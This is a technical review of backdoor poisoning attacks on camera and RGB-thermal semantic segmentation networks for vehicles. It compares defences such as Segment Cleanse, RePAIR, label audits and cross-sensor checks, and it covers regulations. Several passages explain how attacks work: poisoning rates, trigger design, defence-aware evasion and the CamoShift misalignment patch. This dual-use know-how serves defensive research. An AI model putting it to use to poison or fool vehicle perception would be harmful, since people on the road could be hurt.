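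This may not have been a fair test of Neural Cleanse. The method is designed to expose the target class, which was "person" in most of the team's digital experiments, so an index for "person" would have been more informative than one for "car", the victim class. The search also assumes that the trigger works on any image, but these backdoors affected only cars. In the second attack, the trigger could be well outside the car's box, so cropping the image to the car removed the surroundings in which the backdoor normally works.

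Segment Cleanse adapts the idea to segmentation. It searches for triggers that change the labels of objects, and if it finds one, it retrains the network to remove the backdoor. The group that proposed the Object-Free attack published it in the same paper. Brosch and Maag gave it 1,000 clean images, a third as many as in the Cityscapes training set. It had to check every possible target class, because a real defender wouldn't know which one the attacker had chosen. The ASRs on DeepLabV3+ were, in per cent:

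| Attack | No defence | Segment Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, nearest-neighbour injection | 88.6 | 0.4 |
| Influencer, pixel random labelling | 97.4 | 0.9 |
| Object-Free | 60.8 | 0.8 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.5 | 3.3 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 96.8 | 37.0 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.0 | 94.2 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 96.9 | 96.9 |

These are the best results for any borrowed defence, because the successes did not reduce clean mIoU, which averaged 74%, about a point higher than without the defence. When Segment Cleanse finds the trigger, it can evidently remove the backdoor without harming the rest of the network.

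Segment Cleanse nearly eliminated the four attacks that use an artificial patch to turn cars into road. ConSeg also turns cars into road, but the defence left its ASR unchanged, which suggests that the search found nothing to remove. A search for a small patch may not reconstruct ConSeg's trigger, which is a whole motorcycle. The road-to-car attack changes background instead of an object, so a search based on objects may overlook it. It's harder to say why the car-to-person attack survived, since its trigger closely resembles the one for turning cars into road.

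Segment Cleanse had little effect on SegFormer. No attack's success rate fell by more than 14 points, and the BADSEG car-to-road attack still succeeded on 81% of pixels. Brosch and Maag retrained only the decoder, the part that turns features into labels. SegFormer's decoder is deliberately small and most of the computation happens in the encoder, so a backdoor in the encoder could survive the retraining. The search might also have failed to find good triggers for this network. Retraining the whole network with the true trigger would show whether the trigger search or the decoder-only retraining failed.

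### No tests on RGB-thermal segmentation

No one has tested any of these defences against the published attack on RGB-thermal segmentation. Both sets of segmentation tests in 2026 used networks that take only colour camera images as input.

The closest available evidence is BADSEG's attack on a single car, which, like the RGB-thermal attack, mislabels only the object that carries the trigger. Fine-tuning on 10% clean data lowered its ASR from 91% to 52%, ABL lowered it to 82%, and pruning hardly changed it. Such an attack should be especially hard to catch with image-level detectors, because even less of the label map changes. The RGB-thermal backdoor might be easier to overwrite, though, because it was learned from 61 poisoned image pairs, compared with 1,400 images for BADSEG's.

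A developer would also have to adapt the defences to paired colour and thermal images. TeCo's fog and brightness changes imitate effects on colour images and would make little physical sense in thermal ones. Segment Cleanse would have to search for a colour patch and a thermal patch together, although searching for the colour patch alone might be enough, since the colour texture played the dominant role in that attack. Fine-tuning needs no such changes, but it needs clean pairs from someone other than the suspect supplier, and few public datasets have matching colour images, thermal images and masks.

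Checking the training images for abrupt changes in brightness may be a better first step. The attack's colour texture starts as random noise and its thermal trigger is a grid of black and white squares, so both could stand out at full strength. The faint version would be harder to detect, and on the FMB dataset it worked almost as well as the full-strength version once the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training pairs.

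## Can the output of a backdoored model be repaired without retraining?

A defence can correct much of a backdoored model's output without retraining it, at least in camera-only networks. Brosch and Maag's RePAIR leaves the weights unchanged and corrects suspicious pixels each time the model runs. On street scenes it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from as much as 97% to below 8%. It works only if the features inside the network still show a car when the output is "road". Nobody has tested whether that holds in an RGB-thermal network.

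### The right answer can survive inside the network

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) tested the idea before RePAIR. It attached six small classifiers to the inner layers of an image classifier with a backdoor that made it label any picture with a white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth inner classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the network's final output 12%, so most of the damage happened in the last few layers. Stopping at the first inner classifier that gave a confident answer cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 17%.

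Brosch and Maag report a similar pattern in segmentation. They divide a network into a feature extractor and a head, which turns features into labels. When a trigger is present, the head may label a car "road" even though the car's features still resemble those of other cars. In DeepLabV3+, this resemblance is clearest in the last stage of the encoder. In SegFormer, no single layer was enough, so RePAIR combines several.

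The best layer to correct depends on the attack, so a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which layer to use. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, repaired image classifiers by subtracting the average change that a trigger makes to the features. When they knew the trigger, correcting the earliest of five layers recovered the right label for 93% of images under one attack, while correcting the last recovered 51%. Under another attack, correcting the earliest layer recovered 3% and correcting the last recovered 88%. Their method also needs a separate detector to flag the triggered images first, which RePAIR doesn't.

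### Moving probability from car to road

Brosch and Maag describe an attack on a pixel as a transfer of probability from the victim class v to the target class t:

q = p + ξ(e_t − e_v)

Here p is the list of class probabilities without the trigger, q is the list with it, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the amount transferred. The term e_t − e_v is a list with +1 for the target, −1 for the victim and 0 for everything else. The victim therefore loses ξ and the target gains ξ, which narrows the gap between them by 2ξ. The target overtakes the victim when

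ξ > (p_v − p_t) / 2

Take a car pixel with three possible classes. The gap between car and road is 0.65, so the label changes once ξ exceeds 0.325:

| | Car | Road | Building | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Car |
| ξ = 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Car |
| ξ = 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Road |

The target also has to beat every other class. Suppose the network is less certain and starts with 0.40 for car, 0.36 for building and 0.24 for road. At ξ = 0.10, road overtakes car by 0.34 to 0.30, but the pixel becomes "building" because building is still at 0.36. It becomes "road" only when ξ exceeds 0.12.

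A defender who knew ξ could undo the attack exactly by moving the same amount back. RePAIR has no access to ξ or p, and a real backdoor may disturb more than two classes. Brosch and Maag therefore treat the formula as a simplification and estimate the direction and size of each correction from the network's features.

### Finding the victim and target classes

RePAIR starts with the trained model and a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. For a convolutional network such as DeepLabV3+, it averages the features of all the pixels that the network labels "car", and does the same for every other class. It then gives each pixel a second, internal label, which is the class whose average is most similar to the pixel's features. It always computes the averages for an image from other images. The averages rely on the suspect network's own labels, which is reasonable as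 long as most cars in the pool don't carry a trigger.

For every ordered pair of classes, RePAIR measures how often the two labels conflict:

conflict score for car → road = pixels with the internal label "car" and the output "road" / all pixels

An unpoisoned network also has some conflicts, for instance along object edges. A backdoor should add many more in one direction, so RePAIR accepts a pair only if it clearly stands out from the others.

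RePAIR needs a longer procedure for SegFormer. For each candidate pair of classes, it trains a small model to combine the evidence from several layers. It first picks two classes, then uses further tests to decide which is the victim and which is the target. If the tests don't agree well enough, RePAIR leaves the network's output unchanged.

RePAIR next needs reference images that show what normal car features look like. It rejects any image in which the internal evidence for the victim has collapsed, or has weakened while shifting unusually far towards the target. It never readmits a rejected image, even if too few remain. RePAIR again stays off unless at least 24 images pass, with at least 75% coverage of the classes. Brosch and Maag call the images that pass "safety-approved" instead of "clean" because nobody has checked them for triggers.

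### Correcting the pixels

On a new image, RePAIR looks for pixels whose output is "road" but whose internal label is "car". It also looks for subtler signs, because a trigger can weaken the internal evidence. One test measures how much the road probability exceeds the car probability at a pixel and compares this gap with the gap at similar reference pixels. If the gap is normally 0.3 but is 0.9 at this pixel, the extra 0.6 is suspicious.

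The repair itself begins with the features. RePAIR finds reference car pixels that match the suspicious pixel in everything except the difference between car and road, and moves the pixel's features towards theirs. It then runs the rest of the network again. If that doesn't restore the car label, RePAIR can adjust the two classes' scores directly:

correction = required lead − (car score − road score)

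RePAIR adds half the correction to the car score and subtracts the other half from the road score. With a car score of 3, a road score of 5 and a required lead of 1, the full correction is 3, which raises the car score to 4.5 and lowers the road score to 3.5. RePAIR sometimes applies only part of the correction.

Changing the features at one pixel can affect its neighbours when the network runs again. A final check therefore finds pixels outside the suspicious area that have newly become "road" and restores their original labels. Because the check covers only the target class, it wouldn't remove a car label that the repair had spread onto the road beside the car, and a vehicle might brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

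### How much of the attack can remain

Brosch and Maag derive an upper limit on the ASR after repair. An attacked pixel can keep the false label because RePAIR misses it, or because RePAIR finds it but fails to correct it. To calculate the limit, they add the shares of attacked pixels in these two cases, multiply the sum by the original ASR, and add any victim pixels that RePAIR itself turns into the target class.

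Suppose the original ASR is 95%, RePAIR misses 2% of the attacked pixels, and the correction fails on 3% of the pixels it finds. With no new errors, the remaining ASR is

0.95 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.047, or 4.7%

If RePAIR has identified the right pair of classes, it can miss at most the attacked pixels that have lost their internal evidence for the victim class. If half the attacked pixels had lost that evidence, the limit in this example would rise to about 49%, although the subtler tests might still catch some of those pixels.

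The limit follows from counting the ways a repair can fail, so it doesn't guarantee a low ASR. The paper also doesn't report how often the victim evidence survived in its experiments. The low ASRs suggest that it usually did, but measuring its survival directly at several layers would have tested the central claim more strongly.

### Results on street scenes

Brosch and Maag tested RePAIR on Cityscapes with a 10% poisoning rate. The ASRs before and after repair were, in per cent:

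| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, NNI | 88.6 → 1.2 | 26.4 → 0 |
| Influencer, PRL | 97.4 → 1.0 | 28.7 → 0 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 → 1.5 | 89.2 → 0.5 |
| Object-Free | 60.8 → 1.1 | 45.3 → 0 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.5 → 2.4 | 87.4 → 0 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.0 → 1.0 | 86.2 → 0 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 96.9 → 0.5 | 94.1 → 0 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 96.8 → 7.9 | 95.5 → 0.3 |

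These results are much more consistent than those of the borrowed defences, none of which got the car-to-person attack on DeepLabV3+ below 80%. RePAIR's weakest result, 7.9%, is for turning sidewalk into road, possibly because the two surfaces look alike and their internal evidence is hard to separate. However, Zhang and colleagues' class distances for BADSEG were 0.189 between sidewalk and road and only 0.074 between car and road. If closeness were the main problem, the car-to-road attacks should have been harder to repair. Those distances came from another dataset and network, so they don't rule the explanation out.

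The zeros for SegFormer may be a sign of overcorrection. Even an unpoisoned network labels a few car pixels as road, and Lan and colleagues measured 0.13% for theirs. A repaired network that never does so may be labelling too many ambiguous pixels as "car". This would also lower accuracy on ordinary images, and SegFormer's average clean accuracy did fall, from 75.8% to 72.3%. On DeepLabV3+ it rose slightly, from 73.3% to 74.5%.

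The change in clean accuracy varied among networks. On DeepLabV3+, the lowest clean accuracy among the eight networks rose from about 63% to 69%, while the highest fell from 79% to 78%. Perhaps the weakest networks confused the victim and target classes even without a trigger, and RePAIR corrected some of those mistakes as well. Good networks seem to lose a little accuracy, as the highest score on SegFormer also fell, from about 80% to 77%.

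As with the borrowed defences, a low ASR doesn't show that the attacked pixels have regained their correct labels. The paper cites higher accuracy under attack as a sign of recovery, but that score excludes those pixels. RePAIR aims its corrections at the victim class, so most of the attacked pixels probably do become "car" again, though the paper doesn't report what share of them do.

The RePAIR paper doesn't report the method's running time. RePAIR has to search its reference features and run part of the network twice, and a vehicle whose camera records 20 frames per second has 50 milliseconds to process each frame.

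### Everyday photographs, and a backdoor that didn't form

RePAIR did less well on PASCAL VOC, where the attacks turned people into background. On DeepLabV3+, between 5% and 20% of the attacked pixels kept the false label:

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, NNI | 12.2 → 5.4 | 4.8 → 0.1 |
| Influencer, PRL | 15.0 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 0.2 |
| ConSeg | 16.1 → 7.1 | 6.7 → 0.2 |
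| Object-Free | 99.7 → 8.5 | 98.4 → 0.5 |
| BADSEG | 92.1 → 19.7 | 95.8 → 0.3 |

(The paper's main text attributes the 99.7% to ConSeg, but its detailed results give that figure for Object-Free. SegFormer shows the same pattern, so the detailed results are probably right.)

Only Object-Free and BADSEG were strong enough to test the defence properly. Brosch and Maag attribute the weaker results to the dataset's background class, which covers everything outside 20 kinds of object. Its average features blend grass, walls, furniture and much else, and ordinary confusion between people and background can resemble the conflict that a backdoor causes. But results were far better with SegFormer on the same images, so the way RePAIR uses the internal evidence seems to matter as well. The paper reports clean accuracy only after the repair, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

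The attacks on ADE20K reached ASRs of only 2% to 5%, so there was hardly anything to repair, and Brosch and Maag didn't run RePAIR on these networks. But a developer usually doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor, and so needs a defence that stays off or does little harm when there is none. Testing RePAIR on the ADE20K networks, or on the unpoisoned Cityscapes networks that the paper uses only for comparison, could have shown whether it meets this need.

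### Would it work on an RGB-thermal network?

The repair principle doesn't depend on the type of camera, but the published results cover only networks that take a colour image as input. An RGB-thermal version would first need internal features to use as the reference. The fused features at the end of the encoder are the closest match to those RePAIR uses in DeepLabV3+, but they already contain the effects of both triggers.

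Features from before the fusion might be less affected by the backdoor. But many networks fuse at every stage, so only the first stage of each encoder is unaffected by the other sensor, and its features may be too simple for recognising a car. Combining several layers, as RePAIR does for SegFormer, seems more promising than relying on one. A network that keeps its thermal stream separate to the end would provide another reference and allow defences that compare the two sensors directly.

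The trigger in the RGB-thermal attack could make the internal evidence less reliable. Jiao and colleagues optimised it to carry features of the target class, whereas the attacks on Cityscapes used a cartoon, a checkerboard, simple shapes and ordinary objects. A patch with features like a traffic sign's might change the network's internal features as well as the final label. But on an unpoisoned network it turned only 9% of the attacked cars' pixels into "sign", so plenty of the evidence for "car" may survive. Researchers could check this by running a poisoned EAEFNet on images of cars with the trigger and finding the layers at which their features still match those of ordinary cars.

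A single-car attack also leaves less evidence for finding the pair of classes. Suppose the image pool is the whole training set, 5% of the image pairs contain a trigger, and the attacked car typically covers 12,000 of the 307,200 pixels. Even if every attacked pixel produced a conflict, the average conflict score would be

0.05 × 12,000 / 307,200 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Ordinary mistakes along the edges of cars could easily add up to more than that. At a 1% poisoning rate, the figure would be 0.04%. Brosch and Maag tested only a 10% rate and don't say how many images in their pool contained a trigger. For SegFormer, one setting requires at least 12 suspicious images, about the total number of poisoned pairs in FMB at a 1% rate.

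Someone who has only the finished model and some ordinary recordings may have no triggered images. RePAIR would then be unlikely to find the right pair before the first attack. A developer who still has the poisoned training data has a better chance, even without knowing which images are poisoned.

RePAIR corrects pixels individually, so once it has the right pair of classes, an attack on one car may be no harder to repair than an attack on all of them. The closest test is Object-Free, whose patch sits on the object it attacks. RePAIR reduced the attack's ASR on Cityscapes to about 1% or less, but that figure covers the pixels of every car in the image. It also covers only cars, although the attacker in Object-Free can choose a different victim class later. RePAIR works with one pair of classes, so if that pair were car and road, it would presumably not restore a pedestrian with the same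 patch. Brosch and Maag did not test BADSEG's single-object attack or its conditional attack, which activates only on red cars, though both would be useful tests.

Repair would also depend on the dataset. MFNet has a catch-all background class like the one in PASCAL VOC, so an attack that turns cars into background could be hard to repair on MFNet. FMB's more detailed labels are closer to those in Cityscapes.

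### An attacker who knows the defence

RePAIR works because the attacks in these tests didn't need to change the internal features completely. An attacker who expected the defence would try to make an attacked car's features agree with the false label, which would remove the conflict the defence detects. In image classification, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) found that poisoned data alone could greatly reduce the difference between the features of clean and triggered images. This defeated several defences that relied on the difference, although some of it remained.

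Hiding the difference may be harder in segmentation, where the features of a car also help the network label its surroundings. An attacker might have to poison more images or accept a lower ASR, and either would help the developer. Brosch and Maag don't report testing RePAIR against an attacker who knows about it, so the Cityscapes results apply only to attacks designed without it in mind.

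## What else can developers of two-sensor systems do?

Developers could catch the published attack on RGB-thermal segmentation by checking the labels before training. Even if the trigger is well hidden, a person can see that the mask labels a car as something else. Comparing what each camera shows on its own could also help, although it may fail when both images contain a trigger. Fusion networks designed to tolerate attacks address a different problem. None of the main vehicle regulations and standards appears to require a test for backdoors.

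### Checking the labels

The attack in *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* relabels one whole car as "sign" or "bump", so a reviewer who lays the mask over the colour image should notice a car-shaped region with the wrong label. With the default trigger, that region covers more than 4,050 pixels, about the area of a square 64 pixels wide. The faint version of the trigger is no harder to catch this way, because its false label is just as large.

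Some false labels are easier to mistake for honest errors. If an attacker relabels a car as background in MFNet, a reviewer might think the labeller forgot it, correct the mask and move on. It therefore helps to record the true and false class of every mistake. A poisoned dataset repeats the same mistake, such as labelling a dozen large cars "sign", which would be hard to explain as carelessness because honest mistakes should vary.

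A label audit can't detect a backdoor in pretrained weights or clean-label poisoning, in which the labels remain plausible. Nobody appears to have published a clean-label attack on RGB-thermal segmentation.

### How many images to check

If a share r of the images is poisoned and a reviewer checks n images at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned image is

chance = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every false label.

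| Poisoning rate | Chance of a find in 60 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

If 5% of the images have false labels, a reviewer who recognises only half of such images has a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60, and would need to check 119 to raise that chance to 95%.

The reviewer can save time by checking only images with a car large enough to carry the trigger. If half the images qualify, the poisoning rate among them is twice the overall rate, so 29 images are enough if 5% of all images are poisoned, and 149 if 1% are. This works only if the reviewer guesses the victim class correctly.

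For the public RGB-thermal datasets, it makes more sense to check every image pair. At 30 seconds per pair, checking FMB's 1,220 training pairs would take about 10 hours. Checking a million pairs would take more than 8,000 hours, so a company with a dataset of that size would have to rely on samples or software.

A developer who finds one poisoned image needs to check everything from the same supplier. At a 5% poisoning rate, a sample of 60 pairs from FMB would contain about three of the 61 poisoned pairs, and the other 58 would still be enough to plant a backdoor.

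### Letting another model check

A second segmentation model can do much of this work. The developer runs it on the training images and, for each region that it labels "car", calculates

agreement = pixels that the mask also labels "car" / all pixels in the region

An unpoisoned mask should agree on most of the region, except at the edges. A poisoned car would score close to zero, so the developer could have a person review all large regions with low scores.

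The trigger probably wouldn't fool the checking model. On an unpoisoned EAEFNet, it changed only 9% of the attacked cars' pixels to "sign". That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining pixels the network still labelled "car", but labelling a car as a mixture of other classes would be a problem only if the checking model missed the car completely.

The model that checks the labels has to be trained on data from outside the suspect dataset. If the developer splits that dataset in half and trains a model on each half to check the other, both halves will probably contain poisoned images. Each model could then learn the backdoor and confirm the false labels in the other half. Training on a trusted dataset avoids this, though that dataset may use different classes or a different camera. An RGB-only model might be good enough in daylight, and many more labelled datasets are available to train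 it.

### Where the data and weights came from

Developers can check that a downloaded dataset matches the original if the publisher lists its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the code. This check detects tampering by whoever runs a download site, but not by the publisher.

For new recordings, developers can keep the original images and accept only masks from the labelling company. The labeller then cannot add a trigger to the images, but could still use an object that already appears in some scenes as one. Sending a random sample to a second company would expose many false labels, and the sample sizes above apply here too. Developers should also record who captured, labelled and edited each pair, so that they can trace a false label to its source and find others from the same source.

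Pretrained weights are harder to inspect than training data because they have no labels. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher released. A developer with enough data can train the encoders from scratch, or start the colour and thermal encoders from different publishers' weights so that one tampered file doesn't affect both. Either choice may reduce accuracy. The developer still needs to check the labels, because clean encoders can learn a backdoor from poisoned street scenes.

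### Comparing the two sensors

A developer can also train one network on colour images and another on thermal images, and compare their outputs with that of the fused network. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes a similar check against mirrors that create phantom objects in lidar data. A thermal camera pointed at the phantom would record only the temperature of the background, which contradicts the lidar. The paper calls the more general version of this check a "fusion consistency monitor", a software layer that continuously compares detections from different sensors.

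A backdoor is a harder case than a mirror, because all three networks may have learned from the same false labels. In idealised form, their outputs for a car would be:

| Situation | Colour alone | Thermal alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the colour image only | Road | Car | Road |
| A trigger in each image, and each works alone | Road | Road | Road |
| Backdoor that needs both triggers | Car | Car | Road |
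| Dark street, no attack | Background | Car | Car |

The check works in the first case, because the thermal images contain no trigger for the thermal network to learn.

In the second case all the networks agree, and the check finds nothing. This could happen with the published attack. The colour texture dominates in the fused network, but a network trained only on thermal images never sees it, so it might learn the thermal trigger much better. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in their image generator, where the weaker trigger worked when they trained with it alone. A developer who trains separate networks for the check could therefore create the second backdoor that defeats it.

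To avoid this, the developer can train the single-sensor networks on trusted data, or run the fused network with one image hidden. Hiding an image keeps any imbalance between the triggers, so the thermal-only output might still be "car". But most fused networks do badly with a missing image unless they were trained for it.

An attacker who expected the check might aim for the third case. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tried to build such backdoors in models that take both an image and text. The training data included examples with only one of the two triggers, to teach the model to respond only to both together. This worked only partly, because the text trigger alone still activated the backdoor much more often than the image trigger alone, and the success rate with both triggers generally fell. If the same holds for two cameras, an attacker would have to give up some reliability to avoid the check.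 Developers could detect even a perfect version by comparing the fused output with the other two.

Blocking one sensor's trigger may not be enough either. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes an attack on a model that already has a backdoor triggered by text. The attacker computes a change to the image that produces the same malicious output, without altering the text or the model's weights. To do this, the attacker needs full access to the model and must know the original trigger. An equivalent attack on an RGB-thermal network would use the thermal image to activate a backdoor planted through the colour image, but no one seems to have tried it.

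### Honest disagreement at night

The last row of the table shows why a simple alarm for any disagreement would be impractical. Suppose each single-sensor network misses 5% of cars, independently of the other. They would disagree on

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

or 9.5% of cars, without an attacker. If the colour network misses 40% of cars on a dark road, this rises to 41%. Real attacks would be so rare that practically every alarm would be false.

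Results from Bie and colleagues suggest how far the sensors can differ. They recorded pedestrians between 8 in the morning and 10 at night, in winter, spring and summer. Their detector's average precision, in per cent, was:

| Input | Boxes must overlap by half | Boxes must overlap by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| Thermal | 92.8 | 52.2 |
| Both | 96.1 | 66.3 |

These scores combine day and night, so the gap in the dark may be larger. The thermal camera can also miss someone, since thick winter clothing hides much of their upper-body heat. Cars should cause fewer disagreements on average, because networks segment them about equally well from RGB or thermal images on MFNet.

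*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* recommends weighting each sensor's evidence by how reliable that sensor is at the time. It points out that an object missing from the colour image at night is not in itself a sign of an attack. It also suggests considering how uncertain each detection is and whether it persists from frame to frame.

For backdoors that hide cars, a better rule would raise an alarm only when a reliable single-sensor output shows a car and the fused output doesn't. On the dark street in the table, the thermal and fused networks both find the car, so there would be no alarm. The rule would still catch the first and third cases.

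The vehicle then has to decide whether to brake. If it brakes whenever either camera shows a car, an attacker needs to fool only one camera to make it brake for nothing. This is a realistic concern with thermal cameras. *Heat is On*, the test-time attack on thermal image processing, created false obstacles with a 91% success rate in real-world tests, according to the survey. If the vehicle instead brakes only when both cameras show a car, hiding one becomes easier.

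It might be better to use the comparison on the training data, where a false alarm takes 30 seconds of a reviewer's time instead of causing an emergency stop. If the trigger is only in the colour images, the colour network should learn the false labels easily, while the thermal network's predictions should keep differing from them. A large car that only one network fits well would be worth checking. Paired triggers could weaken this signal too, but the reviewer would still have the mask.

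### Attacking the alignment between the cameras

All these comparisons assume that a car appears in the same place in both images. CamoShift, the test-time attack on detectors in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, targets this assumption. It leaves the car where it is in the colour image, removes it from the infrared image, fills the hole with plausible background, and pastes the car back a short distance away. A small network chooses the distance:

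shift = 1.5 × s × tanh(g)

Here g is the network's output, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The value of s is 8, 16 or 32 pixels, depending on the object's size, so the largest shift in each direction is 12, 24 or 48 pixels. The optimisation favours shifts that lower the detector's confidence, make the two sets of features disagree at the original position, and flatten the response of the fused features.

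CamoShift succeeded 57% to 66% of the time on four datasets against COMO, a detector designed to correct for misaligned images. CDUPatch, an earlier patch that leaves the images aligned, succeeded 24% to 55% of the time. Success means the detector found nothing at either the original or the shifted position. On the DroneVehicle dataset, the same CamoShift patches succeeded 87% of the time against C2Former, another detector designed to align its features, and 78% against a plainer detector based on YOLOv8. Alignment modules of this kind are designed to correct a slight shift of the whole image, but CamoShift moves a single object.

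Standard defences helped only a little. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) lowered the attack's success rate on YOLOv8 from 78% to 52%. Removing noise from the features or cleaning up the input left it at 73% to 75%.

A patch on a real car wouldn't normally shift where the car appears in the thermal image, so the results show how much fusion depends on alignment rather than how likely this attack is. The experiments don't include the shift without the patch, so they don't show how much harm misalignment does by itself.

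Misalignment is common even without an attacker. *FusionRegister* (2026) describes it as a major challenge in fusing infrared and visible images, one that causes ghosting and distortion. A check between sensors must therefore tolerate some shift, which is difficult for small objects. If a 100-pixel-wide car moves sideways by 12 pixels, its two outlines still have an IoU of 88 / 112, or 79%. For a person 24 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an IoU of 12 / 36, or 33%. A threshold strict enough to catch a shifted car could repeatedly flag ordinary pedestrians.

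Better alignment would make the comparison more reliable. *Improving Misaligned Multi-modality Image Fusion with One-stage Progressive Dense Registration* (2023) aligns the images before fusing them, while *FusionRegister* fuses them first and then corrects the misaligned areas. Neither approach will probably disturb the published backdoor, because its two triggers occupy the same spot on the car and are already aligned.

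### Fusion designed to tolerate attacks

Some researchers have tried to make the fusion step resistant to attack. In *PAIF*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) merged the infrared and visible images into one and gave it to a segmentation network. They tested this system with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of making adversarial examples. PGD changes every pixel in several small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error, and keeps the total change to each pixel below a limit. The limits in their tests were 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for most people to notice.

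They first compared ways of building the fusion network. Weighting the two sensors separately at each position held up best under attack, better than taking the larger value or a fixed average. They then searched automatically for a robust combination of layers and trained the result on attacked images of varying strength. The mIoU on MFNet, in per cent, was:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, limit 4 | PGD, limit 8 |
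|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 50.7 | 32.8 | 26.7 |
| PAIF's adversarial training | 51.8 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

PAIF's training doubled the score under attack but lowered the score on clean images by almost 5 points. The paper's main comparison lists the 56.5% and 36.1% scores in the same row, but they come from differently trained versions of the network, and neither version achieves both. The attack was fairly weak, with only five steps, and a longer one might lower the scores further.

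Liu and colleagues also tested three networks that, like most RGB-thermal segmentation networks, fuse features instead of images. Even after standard adversarial training, these networks scored only 12% to 19% at the lower limit. Liu and colleagues argue that merging the images first protects useful information better, and the gap is wide enough to take their argument seriously. They didn't test EAEFNet.

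In 2025, Li, Yu and colleagues published *A²RNet*, another attack-resistant fusion network. The same year, in *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia*, Di Wang, Xianghao Jiao, Jinyuan Liu and Xin Fan proposed a framework that combines alignment, fusion and segmentation and is meant to withstand both misalignment and adversarial attacks. Wang and Jiao also co-wrote the RGB-thermal backdoor paper, which cites this framework and PAIF but doesn't test the attack against either.

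### Why this doesn't establish resistance to backdoors

Adversarial training looks for network weights that

minimise the average, over all training images, of the largest loss that a change within the limit can cause

Adversarial training assumes that the labels in the masks are correct, which is reasonable for a test-time attack but not for poisoned data. If a car with a trigger is labeled "road", the method searches for small input changes that would make the network predict "car", then trains it to predict "road" despite them. This could make the false prediction harder to change.

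Another problem is that PAIF's strongest test changes pixels by at most 8 levels, while a full-strength trigger can change them by as much as 255. Even the faint version, with an opacity of 0.1 in the colour image and 0.2 in the thermal one, can change pixels by up to about 25 and 51 levels respectively. A network that withstands changes of up to 8 levels won't necessarily withstand these.

Robust training might still weaken some backdoors by accident, for instance by making the network rely less on fine texture. Researchers could easily test this by poisoning 5% of PAIF's training pairs, training it as usual, and measuring the attack success rate. This test would be needed even if PAIF had a high PGD score.

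### Defences built for several sensors

No backdoor defence designed for RGB-thermal segmentation appears to have been published by December 2026. Nobody has proposed a dedicated defence against backdoors in lidar segmentation or 3D detectors either, according to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles. Developers are left with defences made for single-camera systems. These either repair the trained model or correct its output.

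Research on models with several inputs has focused on how the attacks work. Wang and colleagues hope that their method of measuring how much each trigger contributes to an attack will help others develop defences. It could at least show a defender which input to focus on, but it requires knowing the trigger, and a developer who suspects that a model has a backdoor usually doesn't know it.

### What regulations and standards require

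The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). In countries that apply it, an authority may approve a type of vehicle only if the manufacturer has assessed the vehicle's risks exhaustively, protected it against the risks found, and tested the protection sufficiently. The manufacturer must also manage risks from suppliers and keep the risk assessment up to date.

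These duties are broad enough to cover poisoned training data. The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and manufacturers must consider "other relevant threats" as well as those the regulation lists. A dishonest labelling company would ordinarily count as a supplier risk. But the general testing requirements don't prescribe a backdoor test. The authority checks documents and tests a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer overlooks poisoning or rates it as low, the authority may never test for it.

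The regulation also requires vehicles to log data that helps investigators analyse attacks. A backdoor would be difficult to find in a log of network traffic or software changes, because the attacker does nothing to the vehicle while it is in use. Investigators would need the camera images from before the incident, and preferably the exact version of the model.

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the requirements of Regulation 155 correspond closely to it, which gives manufacturers a reason to follow it. Its central procedure is a threat analysis and risk assessment. For an RGB-thermal network, a manufacturer could list the training masks as an asset, a labeller who changes them as an attack path, and a collision with an undetected car as the harm.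 It would then rate how severe and feasible the attack is and decide what to do. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* recommends this kind of analysis for deliberate interference with thermal sensing, but notes that current standards don't necessarily list such threats.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. Its approach to data quality should make label checks a normal part of development. These checks would help against poisoning even if they are meant to catch accidental errors.

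The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses backdoors most directly. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats backdoor poisoning as a separate category and discusses defences such as cleaning the training data and reconstructing the trigger. The taxonomy is a reference work, so it doesn't require anyone to run a test.

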